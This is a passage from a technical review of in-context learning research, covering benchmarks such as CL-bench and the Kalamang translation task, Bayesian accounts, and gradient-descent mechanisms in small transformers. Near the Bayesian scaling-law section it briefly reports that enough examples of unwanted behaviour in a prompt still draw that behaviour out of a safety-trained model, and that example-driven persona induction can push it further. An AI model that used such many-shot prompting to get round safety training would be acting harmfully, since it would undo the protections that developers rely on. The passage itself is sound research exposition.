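But the drop was small. The slope of the line he fitted to the results was −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts and −0.4 or −0.5 for the other main styles. If these are percentage points per step from one test set to the next, the models' scores with chain-of-thought prompts fell by about six points over the whole range, and GPT-4o's fell by about eleven. The standard deviation of the chain-of-thought slope was 1.9, which is larger than the slope. He had also counted answers in the wrong format as wrong, and once he separated them from real mistakes, chain-of-thought prompts were no longer clearly more sensitive than the other styles.

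His other evidence is that the models did much better on some tasks than on others. A very simple machine, which reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in, can both find "abcabb" and check a route through a maze. The models' best averages on these two tasks were 31 points apart, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to learn rules of that kind. Conventional methods such as decision trees also beat the models' average on about half the tasks where he compared them, but the comparison isn't fair, because he trained those methods on 2,000 examples and gave the language models at most 100. In a summary on Microsoft's website, de Wynter calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm", though a limited one. That fits his data better than the paper's own phrase, "relatively weak". Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled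 Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, also used randomly generated languages to look for such limits.

The models did worst on the vending machine's balance, the only answer that was a number. The best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped. Numbers in themselves are not the obstacle, since a pretrained language model can learn to sort points with many coordinates into two classes when the prompt has enough examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) also showed that small transformers trained only on linear functions could fit a new one about as well as the standard statistical method. De Wynter's models failed even when the prompt described the vending task in words, so their errors may have come from the arithmetic rather than from working out what to calculate.

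All four of de Wynter's models date from 2023 or 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. He left out reasoning models because an experimenter can't control the chain of thought they produce. He conjectures, without data to test it, that they would do better but would remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Reasoning models do still perform poorly when a prompt gives them the grammar of an invented language and asks whether a string belongs to it. As the problems get harder, they sometimes write less reasoning and start to guess. But this task tests whether a model can follow rules it has been given, and the weakness de Wynter reports is in inferring rules from examples.

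### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's description of Kalamang, a word list, and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored the models' translations with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, based on short runs of letters. The best models of the time scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

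In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose context could hold all the materials at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. The model seemed to have learned a language from a grammar book. But grammar books contain translated example sentences as well as explanations, and a model might use only the examples.

Aycock and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) by separating the book's translated sentences from its grammatical explanations. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the translated sentences. They also fine-tuned a conventional translation model, and it did about as well as a language model with the book in its context. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as labelling the grammatical parts of a sentence.

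The models still learned something from their context, since they could not have known the Kalamang words beforehand. But Aycock and colleagues dispute that they learned it by studying the grammar. A student who reads that the verb comes last in Kalamang can apply this rule to any sentence. The models seem instead to have worked mainly from sentences that resembled the one they had to translate, much as Bertsch and colleagues found for classification with a thousand examples.

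### New knowledge from documents

People more often give a model a manual, a contract or a set of measurements than a grammar. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a test, CL-bench, around such material. Its 500 contexts average about 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 65,000, and each contains knowledge that a model should not have from pretraining. The experts who wrote the contexts invented some of this knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. In other contexts they altered real facts or used material too recent or specialised for most training data.

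The experts wrote 1,899 tasks about these contexts, each with a list of yes-or-no requirements (16.6 per task on average). A model solves a task only if its answer meets every requirement. This standard is strict, since a model with a 95% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, would solve the task only 42% of the time.

The researchers tested ten models, all set to reason before answering. On average, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, including its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time, as did people who checked a hundred of them. Even so, an error rate of several per cent matters when the best score is 23.7%. The researchers did not measure how many of the tasks a person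 could solve.

To check that the tasks depended on their contexts, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks and ran GPT-5.1 again. It solved 0.9% of them, so nearly all of its successes come from what it reads. This doesn't show how much the model has to learn, because even a question that only requires finding the right line in a document can't be answered without the document. They say their test supplies new knowledge but relies on reasoning skills the model already has.

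In one published example, the context is the documentation of an invented system for controlling delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous goods in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks using a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro could only have learned from the documentation that the command doesn't exist, and it correctly refused to use it. But its alternative left out the airspace request, which the documentation makes compulsory, and never specified the drone or the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

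In the other, the context is a table with the position of an electron at successive moments as it spirals through a magnetic field, and the question is at what angle it entered. GPT-5.2 divided the first change in position by the time elapsed. This gave a speed of 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it, and so an angle of

arctan(4.54 / 8.91) = 27.0°

That is the right answer, but GPT-5.2 failed the task because it didn't explain why it assumed the field pointed along the z-axis or state the units of the table's columns. The physics is in any textbook, so only the numbers and the instructions for presenting the answer were new in this context.

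### Applying rules and finding them

Dou and colleagues sorted the contexts into four categories. In the first three, the context states the knowledge, rules or procedures that the model has to apply. In the fourth, which they call empirical discovery and simulation, the context contains data or a simulated environment, and the model has to work out the underlying regularities. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by three of the models.

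| Category | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge (e.g. a fictional legal system) | 25.3 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| Systems of rules (e.g. a new game) | 23.7 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| Procedures (e.g. a product manual) | 23.8 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 18.1 | 15.1 | 10.1 |

The ten models averaged 11.8% on the fourth category, about six points below the other categories. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that inferring a law from data is harder for current models than applying one they have been given.

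Induction may well be harder for models, but the figures are weak evidence for it. The contexts in the fourth category are the longest, with an average of 16,700 tokens, and length alone lowers scores. Most models solved 25% to 35% of the tasks when the context had fewer than 4,000 tokens and only 5% to 10% when it had more than 32,000. The category also combines different kinds of tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those that use experimental data, where one would most expect induction, which is well above its overall score. The category's average is low because of observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and simulated environments, where most models solved fewer than 11%. Some of the simulation tasks involve no induction at all. In one, the model is given Ontario's regulations on lifts and has to name the corporation that appears in them repeatedly.

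Differences within the other categories are just as large. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, but most solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems, even though the context includes the rules in both cases. Models were also much better at finding and applying a provision in a set of regulations than at giving legal advice on a complicated situation.

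The results are also compatible with those for Kalamang, where the models got little from the explanations. Translating a sentence means applying many grammar rules at once, and the book also included translations to imitate. A CL-bench context that describes an invented piece of software may offer nothing comparable to imitate, so the model has to get the right command from the description.

### Why the models fail

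Dou and colleagues classified the failed answers. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% ignored something in the context, and 60% to 66% misused something in it. A third or more had the wrong format, and one answer could have several of these faults. The better models ignored the context less often but misused it about as often as the others. More reasoning improved results only modestly. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.7% at its highest, and Kimi K2, which gained the most, improved by 5.7 points.

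Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked at the individual requirements within each task. In their run, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning solved 22.55% of the tasks but met 76.01% of the requirements. It missed exactly one requirement on 281 tasks, and counting those tasks as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

Three quarters of the requirements that caused these near-misses concerned local specifications rather than facts. Local specifications are Zhong and colleagues' term for rules in the context about what a valid answer must look like or include. Suppose a model has to check a log of events for anomalies, and the documentation says that whenever an event number is missing, the report must contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that finds the missing number but describes it in its own words fails the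 task, even though it interpreted the data correctly.

To find out how common such rules are, the researchers sorted all the benchmark's requirements with two automatic classifiers and left out cases where the two disagreed. At least 55.4% test whether the answer follows a local specification, and 22.6% test the answer's content. A model could infer only 23.3% of the specifications from the user's question. But 95.5% can be traced to something in the question or the context, so they aren't arbitrary preferences of the graders. Most are stated explicitly, but they are scattered through parts of the document that seem to have little to do with the question.

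This explains why better search did not help much. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods that retrieve relevant passages, reorganise the context or have the model review its answer. None scored more than one point higher than giving GPT-5.1 the whole context. A search for passages about missing event numbers may well find the right data but miss the rule about the flag.

It also means that the score of 23.7% understates how much models learn from documents. A model that meets three quarters of the requirements, in tasks it almost never solves without the document, has clearly learned a good deal from it. Its main weakness is failing to notice which parts of what it has read apply to the answer it is writing. This is serious in practice, because missing a single requirement can be dangerous, as when a drone takes off without clearance.

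To test their diagnosis, Zhong and colleagues had models go through the context and list everything a valid answer must comply with, without seeing the graders' requirements. Each model then wrote a draft, checked it against the list and corrected it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, from 14.14% to 19.42%. Lists from other tasks lowered the score below its starting point, and the same amount of general self-criticism brought no improvement, so the gain came from the content of the lists. Neither paper tested the more capable models released since, so these results don't show how the best current systems would score.

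The lists covered 94.4% of the specifications that the graders checked for, so the models can find nearly all of these rules when told to look for them. But even when given its own list, GPT-5.1 still failed more than 70% of the tasks. It evidently finds the rules more easily than it follows all of them in the same answer.

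## Is in-context learning a form of Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference is a method of revising the probabilities of hypotheses using evidence. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the evidence is considered, and its posterior is its probability afterward. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and scaling the results so that they add up to one.

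One explanation of in-context learning is that a language model's predictions follow Bayes' rule, at least approximately. The hypotheses are the tasks that could have produced the text in the context, the prior comes from pretraining, and the demonstrations are the evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt contains glowing film reviews, each labelled "negative". If the task is to sort reviews by sentiment, with some mistakes (task A), each of these labels has a probability of 0.2. If the task is to sort them with the labels reversed (task B), the probability is 0.8. Reversed labels are unusual, so A has a prior probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1.

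After one example, prior times likelihood is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B. The posterior of B is therefore 0.08/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.31. Each further example repeats the calculation, using the previous posterior as the new prior.

| Examples labelled "negative" | Probability of task A | Probability of task B | Probability that the next label is "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
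| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last column is the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions of all the tasks and weights each by the task's current probability:

p(output | context) = Σ<sub>tasks</sub> p(output | task, context) × p(task | context)

After two examples, the prediction is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.64 ≈ 0.58. A predictor that works this way never has to settle on one task. As examples arrive, the weights shift and the prediction changes.

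B starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each example multiplies the odds by four because its label is four times as probable under B as under A. Each example therefore adds the same amount to the log odds, so the probability of B follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while B is improbable, then quickly, and levels off near one.

### Hidden tasks in the pretraining text

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued that language models can learn to do Bayesian inference from ordinary next-token prediction, without being trained explicitly to apply Bayes' rule, because documents are coherent over long stretches. For example, a short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and a model predicts the later sentences better if it uses the earlier ones to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues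 call this hidden property of a document a concept, and it corresponds to the task in the example above. When a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", the same inference makes "Polish" the likely continuation for Marie Curie.

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. A biography of Einstein would hardly jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples is improbable under the very concept the model should infer. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. For every wrong concept θ, the evidence against it in one example must outweigh the distortion from the joins:

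Σ<sub>j</sub> KL<sub>j</sub>(θ\*‖θ) > ε<sub>start</sub> + ε<sub>delim</sub>

Here θ\* is the right concept, and the sum runs over the tokens of one example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable a token drawn from the right concept is under that concept than under the wrong one. The two ε terms bound the errors caused by the unnatural start of each example and by the separator between examples. If the condition holds, the most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because they add evidence without increasing these errors. The inputs, as well as the labels, therefore help to identify the concept.

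The proof needs strong assumptions. Documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. The language model must match the probabilities of the pretraining text exactly. The concept behind the prompt must be one of those in pretraining, and no separator between examples may be much more typical of one concept than of another.

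To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence without attention. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 16-layer one reached 85%, and an LSTM reached 96%. In-context learning therefore doesn't depend on attention, although the LSTM may have had an advantage because it resembles the process that generated the data.

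They then removed the features the theory depends on. Additional examples in the prompt did not help when all the pretraining documents came from a single concept, or when pretraining used random transitions between tokens, even though the random data contained every possible transition. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from pretraining.

Bayes' rule predicts this last failure, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The same prediction makes the theory hard to apply to real language models, which have learned invented labels and Kalamang words from context. A broader set of hypotheses might explain these cases, since "attach an arbitrary label to each category" could be a familiar task even when the labels are new. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) develops a similar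 idea. It keeps the Bayesian reading, but the model infers a process built from parts, as sentences are built from phrases, instead of choosing among fixed concepts, so familiar parts can form an unfamiliar task.

### How many examples are enough

A guarantee that requires infinitely many examples is of little use for prompts with ten. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua proved that a finite number is enough to learn a task in context, and that under their assumptions tasks are efficiently learnable in the polynomial sense they defined. Their proof also allows for imperfect pretraining and covers mixtures of tasks in general, not just hidden Markov models.

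So few examples suffice because independent pieces of evidence multiply. If task B in the example above produces the labels, 80% of them are reversed and 20% are not, so the log odds in favour of B rise on average by 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4, or 0.83, per example. After ten examples, the odds have typically grown by a factor of about 4,000. Wies and colleagues showed that the weight of every wrong task shrinks exponentially in this way, at a rate set by the divergence between the tasks.

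They describe their assumptions as mild. Pretraining must be able to bring the model's probabilities as close to the true ones as desired, using a polynomial number of examples. Every task must have some minimum prior probability, and every token some minimum probability in any context. Within a task, texts on either side of a line break must be nearly independent. The tasks must differ enough from one another, and the correct label must be more probable than the others by a sufficient margin.

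That margin must be at least 4(1 − c<sub>1</sub>²), where c<sub>1</sub> measures how close the texts are to independence and equals 1 when they are completely independent. If c<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, the right label must be at least 76 percentage points more probable than any other, which is a larger gap than many real tasks have.

The guarantee still holds when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. Wies and colleagues connect this with the random-label experiments of 2022 and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. But the result follows largely from the requirement that tasks differ enough. Because a single label can supply only limited evidence, this requirement excludes pairs of tasks that share the same texts and differ only in their labels, like A and B above. Without such pairs, the texts alone identify the task, and wrong labels can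 do no lasting harm. Kossen and colleagues found that in real models the harm from random labels grows with the number of examples, which suggests that such pairs do remain possible after pretraining. Wies and colleagues left open whether their result extends to tasks absent from pretraining.

### The martingale test

The theorems show that a good enough predictor would behave like a Bayesian one on certain kinds of data, but experiments are needed to show whether existing language models do. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that exact Bayesian prediction must have whenever the order of the data carries no information.

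They illustrate it with a drug trial. Results are in for 50 of 100 patients, and a company asks a language model to generate the other 50 so that it can decide whether to stop early. The patients are exchangeable, which means that any order of the same results is equally probable. The prediction for patient 51 should then equal the prediction for patient 100, averaged over everything the model might generate in between:

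p(Z<sub>n+1</sub> = z | Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>) = p(Z<sub>n+k</sub> = z | Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>)

The martingale property requires that generating invented patients leave the prediction unchanged on average, because those patients contain no information about the drug. The prediction may still change in any single run.

For instance, in the film reviews, the probability that the next label is "negative" is 0.385 after one example. Suppose the predictor generates that label itself and then predicts the probability that the following label is "negative". If it generated "negative", which has probability 0.385, the new prediction is 0.584. If it generated "positive", which has probability 0.615, the new prediction is 0.26. The weighted average of the new predictions is 0.385 × 0.584 + 0.615 × 0.26 = 0.385, the same as the original prediction.

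Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models observations from a known random source, let them continue the series many times, and compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. After seeing 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin, most models stayed within the expected range for the next 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more models left that range when they continued for 100 tosses. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

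Falck and colleagues also checked how fast uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer. The researchers concluded that the experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

That conclusion is sound for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. Simpler evidence for it is that reordering the same demonstrations often changes a model's answers, which could not happen if the model treated them as exchangeable. The long runs of coin tosses are weaker evidence, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore rely mainly on short runs, where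 the coin results were mostly good.

The martingale test may reject only the assumption that the data are exchangeable, not Bayesian inference itself. A Bayesian predictor treats data as exchangeable only if its prior does, and order matters in ordinary text. Even in Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples in a prompt are not independent under the pretraining distribution, and rearranging four examples changed their small transformers' accuracy by 10 to 40 points. A model that has learned from text that later statements tend to replace earlier ones might fail the test and still follow Bayes' rule, with a prior that suits documents better than coin tosses. But if any departure from exchangeability can be attributed to an unusual prior, the Bayesian account becomes very hard to refute.

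### Approximate Bayesian prediction

A common reply to the test is that models may be approximately Bayesian. For this to mean anything, someone has to measure how large the error is. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian prediction fails and calculate what the failure costs in log loss, the same measure that scores predictions in pretraining. They show that the average cost of presenting the data in one particular order has two parts:

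cost of one order = cost of the prediction averaged over all orders + penalty for order sensitivity

The penalty is never negative, and it is zero only if order makes no difference. In the experiments, two Qwen2.5 models read 256 symbols from a random source and predicted the next one. With two possible symbols, the prediction loss was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's for the model with 7 billion weights, and 0.011 bits higher for the one with 14 billion. With four symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. By comparison, a fair coin toss carries one bit of information.

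These numbers are small, but after 256 observations almost any sensible method makes nearly the same prediction as Bayes' rule, including counting how often each symbol has occurred. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with counting, which differs most from Bayes' rule when there is little data. After a single toss that lands heads, counting gives tails a probability of zero, whereas their Bayesian reference gives it 0.25. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, by the widest margin when examples were few. This is better evidence of Bayesian inference than the small losses, but it comes from strings of digits, not the classification and reasoning tasks for which people use few-shot prompts.

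*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tested how models weigh old evidence against new, using dice and bell curves whose true parameters changed over time. The models' updates resembled Bayesian ones, but a rule that gradually gives older observations less weight described them better. Under this rule, an observation from t steps ago counts γ<sup>t</sup> as much as the latest one, where γ is below 1 and varies between models. With γ = 0.9, an observation ten steps back has about a third of its original weight. This agrees with the earlier finding that models lean towards whichever labelling rule came last in the prompt. A Bayesian would also partly discount old observations if the source were changing, but doing so when the source is constant discards useful evidence.

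### Predicting the learning curve

If in-context learning is Bayesian, one should be able to predict how a model's performance rises with the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a formula. In the version for two groups of tasks, the expected probability of the correct next example after n examples is

p<sub>n</sub> = (ρ<sub>+</sub>P<sub>+</sub><sup>Kn+1</sup> + ρ<sub>−</sub>P<sub>−</sub><sup>Kn+1</sup>) / (ρ<sub>+</sub>P<sub>+</sub><sup>Kn</sup> + ρ<sub>−</sub>P<sub>−</sub><sup>Kn</sup>)

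ρ<sub>+</sub> is the prior probability of the right task, and P<sub>+</sub> is the probability that this task gives to a correct example. The terms with a minus sign are the same quantities for the wrong tasks. K measures how much the model learns from each example. With K = 1, ρ<sub>+</sub> = 0.1, P<sub>+</sub> = 0.8, ρ<sub>−</sub> = 0.9 and P<sub>−</sub> = 0.2, the formula gives 0.73 after three examples, as in the table of film reviews. The formula treats all examples as identical, although real examples differ.

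Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three non-Bayesian ones. On small models trained on GINC data, all four fitted the full learning curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted the formulas to only the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best. The priors they recovered were also roughly equal across the five concepts, matching the training data, which used each concept equally often.

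The advantage disappeared on seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the other formulas, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it, because the other formulas fit equally well.

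The formula's parameters do have a meaning, which is useful when comparing models. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights comes in a version that was only pretrained and one that was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. According to the fitted curves, the further training lowered the prior probability of the unwanted behaviours. With enough examples of such behaviour in the prompt, however, the model still produced it. In Bayesian terms, the training had not removed the behaviour from the set of hypotheses.

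Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used a related formula to predict when such a switch happens. They gave an instruction-following Llama 3.1 model up to 128 answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and recorded the probability that its next answer would match. They treat that probability as the model's belief in the persona, in the sense of a number that can be fitted to behaviour. After N examples, its log odds are roughly

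log odds = b + γN<sup>1−α</sup>

where b is the log prior odds, γ (a different quantity from the forgetting factor above) is the strength of the evidence, and α reduces the contribution of later examples. For a Bayesian with independent examples, α would be zero. In the case of the film reviews, b is −2.2 and γ is 1.39, so the odds become even after 1.6 examples. If α were 0.5, it would take 2.5.

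The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern associated with the persona to the model's internal activity. In their theory, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, so the two effects should add in the log odds. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

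This impressive result lets people estimate in advance how many examples will make a model adopt a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference. The formula is a logistic curve with adjustable parameters, and Arora and colleagues had already found that a logistic curve without any Bayesian interpretation fits real models just as well. Later examples count for less, as they should for a Bayesian if they repeat information, but a model that simply makes poor use of long prompts would show the same pattern.

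Recent tests that pose explicit inference problems have been less favourable to the Bayesian view. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights in conversations where evidence arrived turn by turn. The models had to estimate an unknown quantity, forecast outcomes from it, and in the hardest version also allow for the personality of the user who reported the evidence. Larger models accumulated evidence better, but their updates only occasionally matched the correct posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context, but that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. These results count against any claim that language models are Bayesian reasoners in general. They do not directly refute Xie and colleagues, whose theory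 concerns next-token probabilities, because the tasks differ from few-shot prompting.

### What the account explains

The Bayesian account can explain several findings on labels. Examples add little when a familiar task already has a high prior. Random labels do limited damage if the texts and format identify the task. Models learn reversed labels most slowly, as expected if those labels have the lowest prior.

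The Bayesian account fits less well with Kossen and colleagues' finding that models' certainty about reversed labels stopped catching up with their certainty about correct ones. In the worked example, the probability of task B approaches one however small its prior, as long as the labels keep favouring it. Forgetting old examples could produce a plateau by limiting the total weight of the evidence. With γ = 0.9, an endless series of examples counts for no more than ten fresh ones. But forgetting departs from the standard rule, and the theory is less appealing if it needs a different correction for each result.

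A predictor can also improve with more examples without averaging over tasks. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) analysed a predictor that uses only the single set of parameters under which the examples are most probable. They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, its expected error also falls towards zero, in proportion to 1/n for n examples. This predictor is hard to tell apart from a Bayesian one when there are many examples. The two differ mainly when examples are few and several tasks remain plausible.

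Even a perfect match with Bayes' rule would not show how the model computes its predictions. The formula sums over every possible task, but a transformer could produce the same numbers without representing a list of tasks or calculating a posterior for any of them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that small transformers can closely approximate exact posterior predictions in controlled tests, and that Xie and colleagues' theorem holds under its assumptions, but argues that neither result shows that a language model performs Bayesian inference on an arbitrary prompt.

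*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes one way to tell whether a model infers hidden structure or only copies recent tokens. It fits a curve like Bigelow and colleagues' to the model's accuracy and checks whether more complex structures start with a lower prior and so need more evidence. If the model is only copying, complexity should make no difference. But a curve fitted to a model's outputs can't identify the steps that produced them. To find those steps, researchers have to examine the calculations inside the network.

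## Does the model run a learning algorithm as it reads?

In 2022, several research groups proposed that a transformer runs a standard learning algorithm during its forward pass. On this view, the transformer fits a small temporary model to the examples in its context, keeps that model in its internal activity, and uses it to answer the query. If so, training stores a learning procedure in the weights as well as knowledge.

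Most tests of the idea use linear regression, the task of finding the coefficients that turn some input numbers into an output number. The right answer is easy to calculate, and several textbook methods find it in different ways, so researchers can check which method a transformer's predictions resemble. They usually train small transformers from scratch on regression problems instead of text.

### Small transformers that learn regression

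The standard version of the experiment comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues. Their transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and a hidden function multiplied each number by its own coefficient and added up the results:

y = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>20</sub>x<sub>20</sub>

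Each prompt used new random coefficients and listed inputs with their outputs. The transformer had to predict the output for the next input. It trained on 32 million such prompts.

Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients. Least squares, the standard statistical method, picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples, so its error drops to zero at the 20th example. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The transformer also did about as well as least squares with fewer than 20 examples.

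Memorization can't explain this. If the transformer had used the closest of the 32 million functions from its training data, its error would have been about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 functions did nearly as well as the original, although the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5. The weights must therefore contain a fairly general procedure for solving such problems.

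The same training method worked for more complicated functions. For decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests, a transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting them. The comparison favours the transformer because it was trained on millions of trees of exactly this type. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when Garg and colleagues gave it only the signs of the input numbers, which were all the trees tested.

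### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

These results show how well the transformer predicts, but not how it does so. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that it uses gradient descent, the rule that trains a model's weights. The paper showed that a single attention layer can apply this rule to a temporary model of the examples.

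Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. The temporary model predicts wx, with a single coefficient w that starts at 0. Its loss on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> (wx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

and the gradient of this loss is Σ<sub>i</sub> (wx<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)x<sub>i</sub>. At w = 0, the gradient is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w from 0 to 1.0, so the prediction at 3 is 3.0.

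An attention layer can get the same answer without ever calculating w. With η for the learning rate, the prediction after one step is

w<sub>1</sub>x = (η Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>) x = η Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub>x)

The right-hand side describes what an attention head does. The product x<sub>i</sub>x is the head's score for comparing the query with example i, y<sub>i</sub> is the information the head takes from that example, and η is a constant stored in the weights. For the two examples, the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.0, as before. When inputs are lists of numbers, the score is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

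The construction needs two simplifications. Each position in the prompt must hold both an input and its output, and the attention head must use raw scores instead of converting them into proportions that add up to one. Attention without that conversion is called linear attention.

A second layer can take a second step if the first layer has also subtracted from each example's output the part that the temporary model already predicts. With w = 1.0, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, which rises from 3.0 to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result, since its second step takes w to 1.5. Least squares gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6, and each further step of gradient descent halves the remaining distance. The transformer's own weights stay fixed because the layers change the numbers that represent the examples.

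The algebra proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces them by training a single linear attention layer on random problems, each with ten coefficients and ten examples. The layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. After a correction for overall scale, the trained weights matched those constructed algebraically, and a layer with weights halfway between the two did equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

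This is unusually direct evidence of a mechanism, because the researchers compared the weights as well as the answers. But a single linear attention layer can't do much, and they suspect that one step of gradient descent is the best update available to it. When they kept the usual conversion of attention scores into proportions (softmax), a single head could no longer match gradient descent, although two heads together can roughly cancel the difference.

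They also gave a two-layer transformer inputs and outputs at separate positions, as in an ordinary prompt. Its behaviour suggested that the first layer copied each output to the position of its input, leaving only the second layer to take a step of gradient descent. Consistent with this, the model did as well as one step rather than two.

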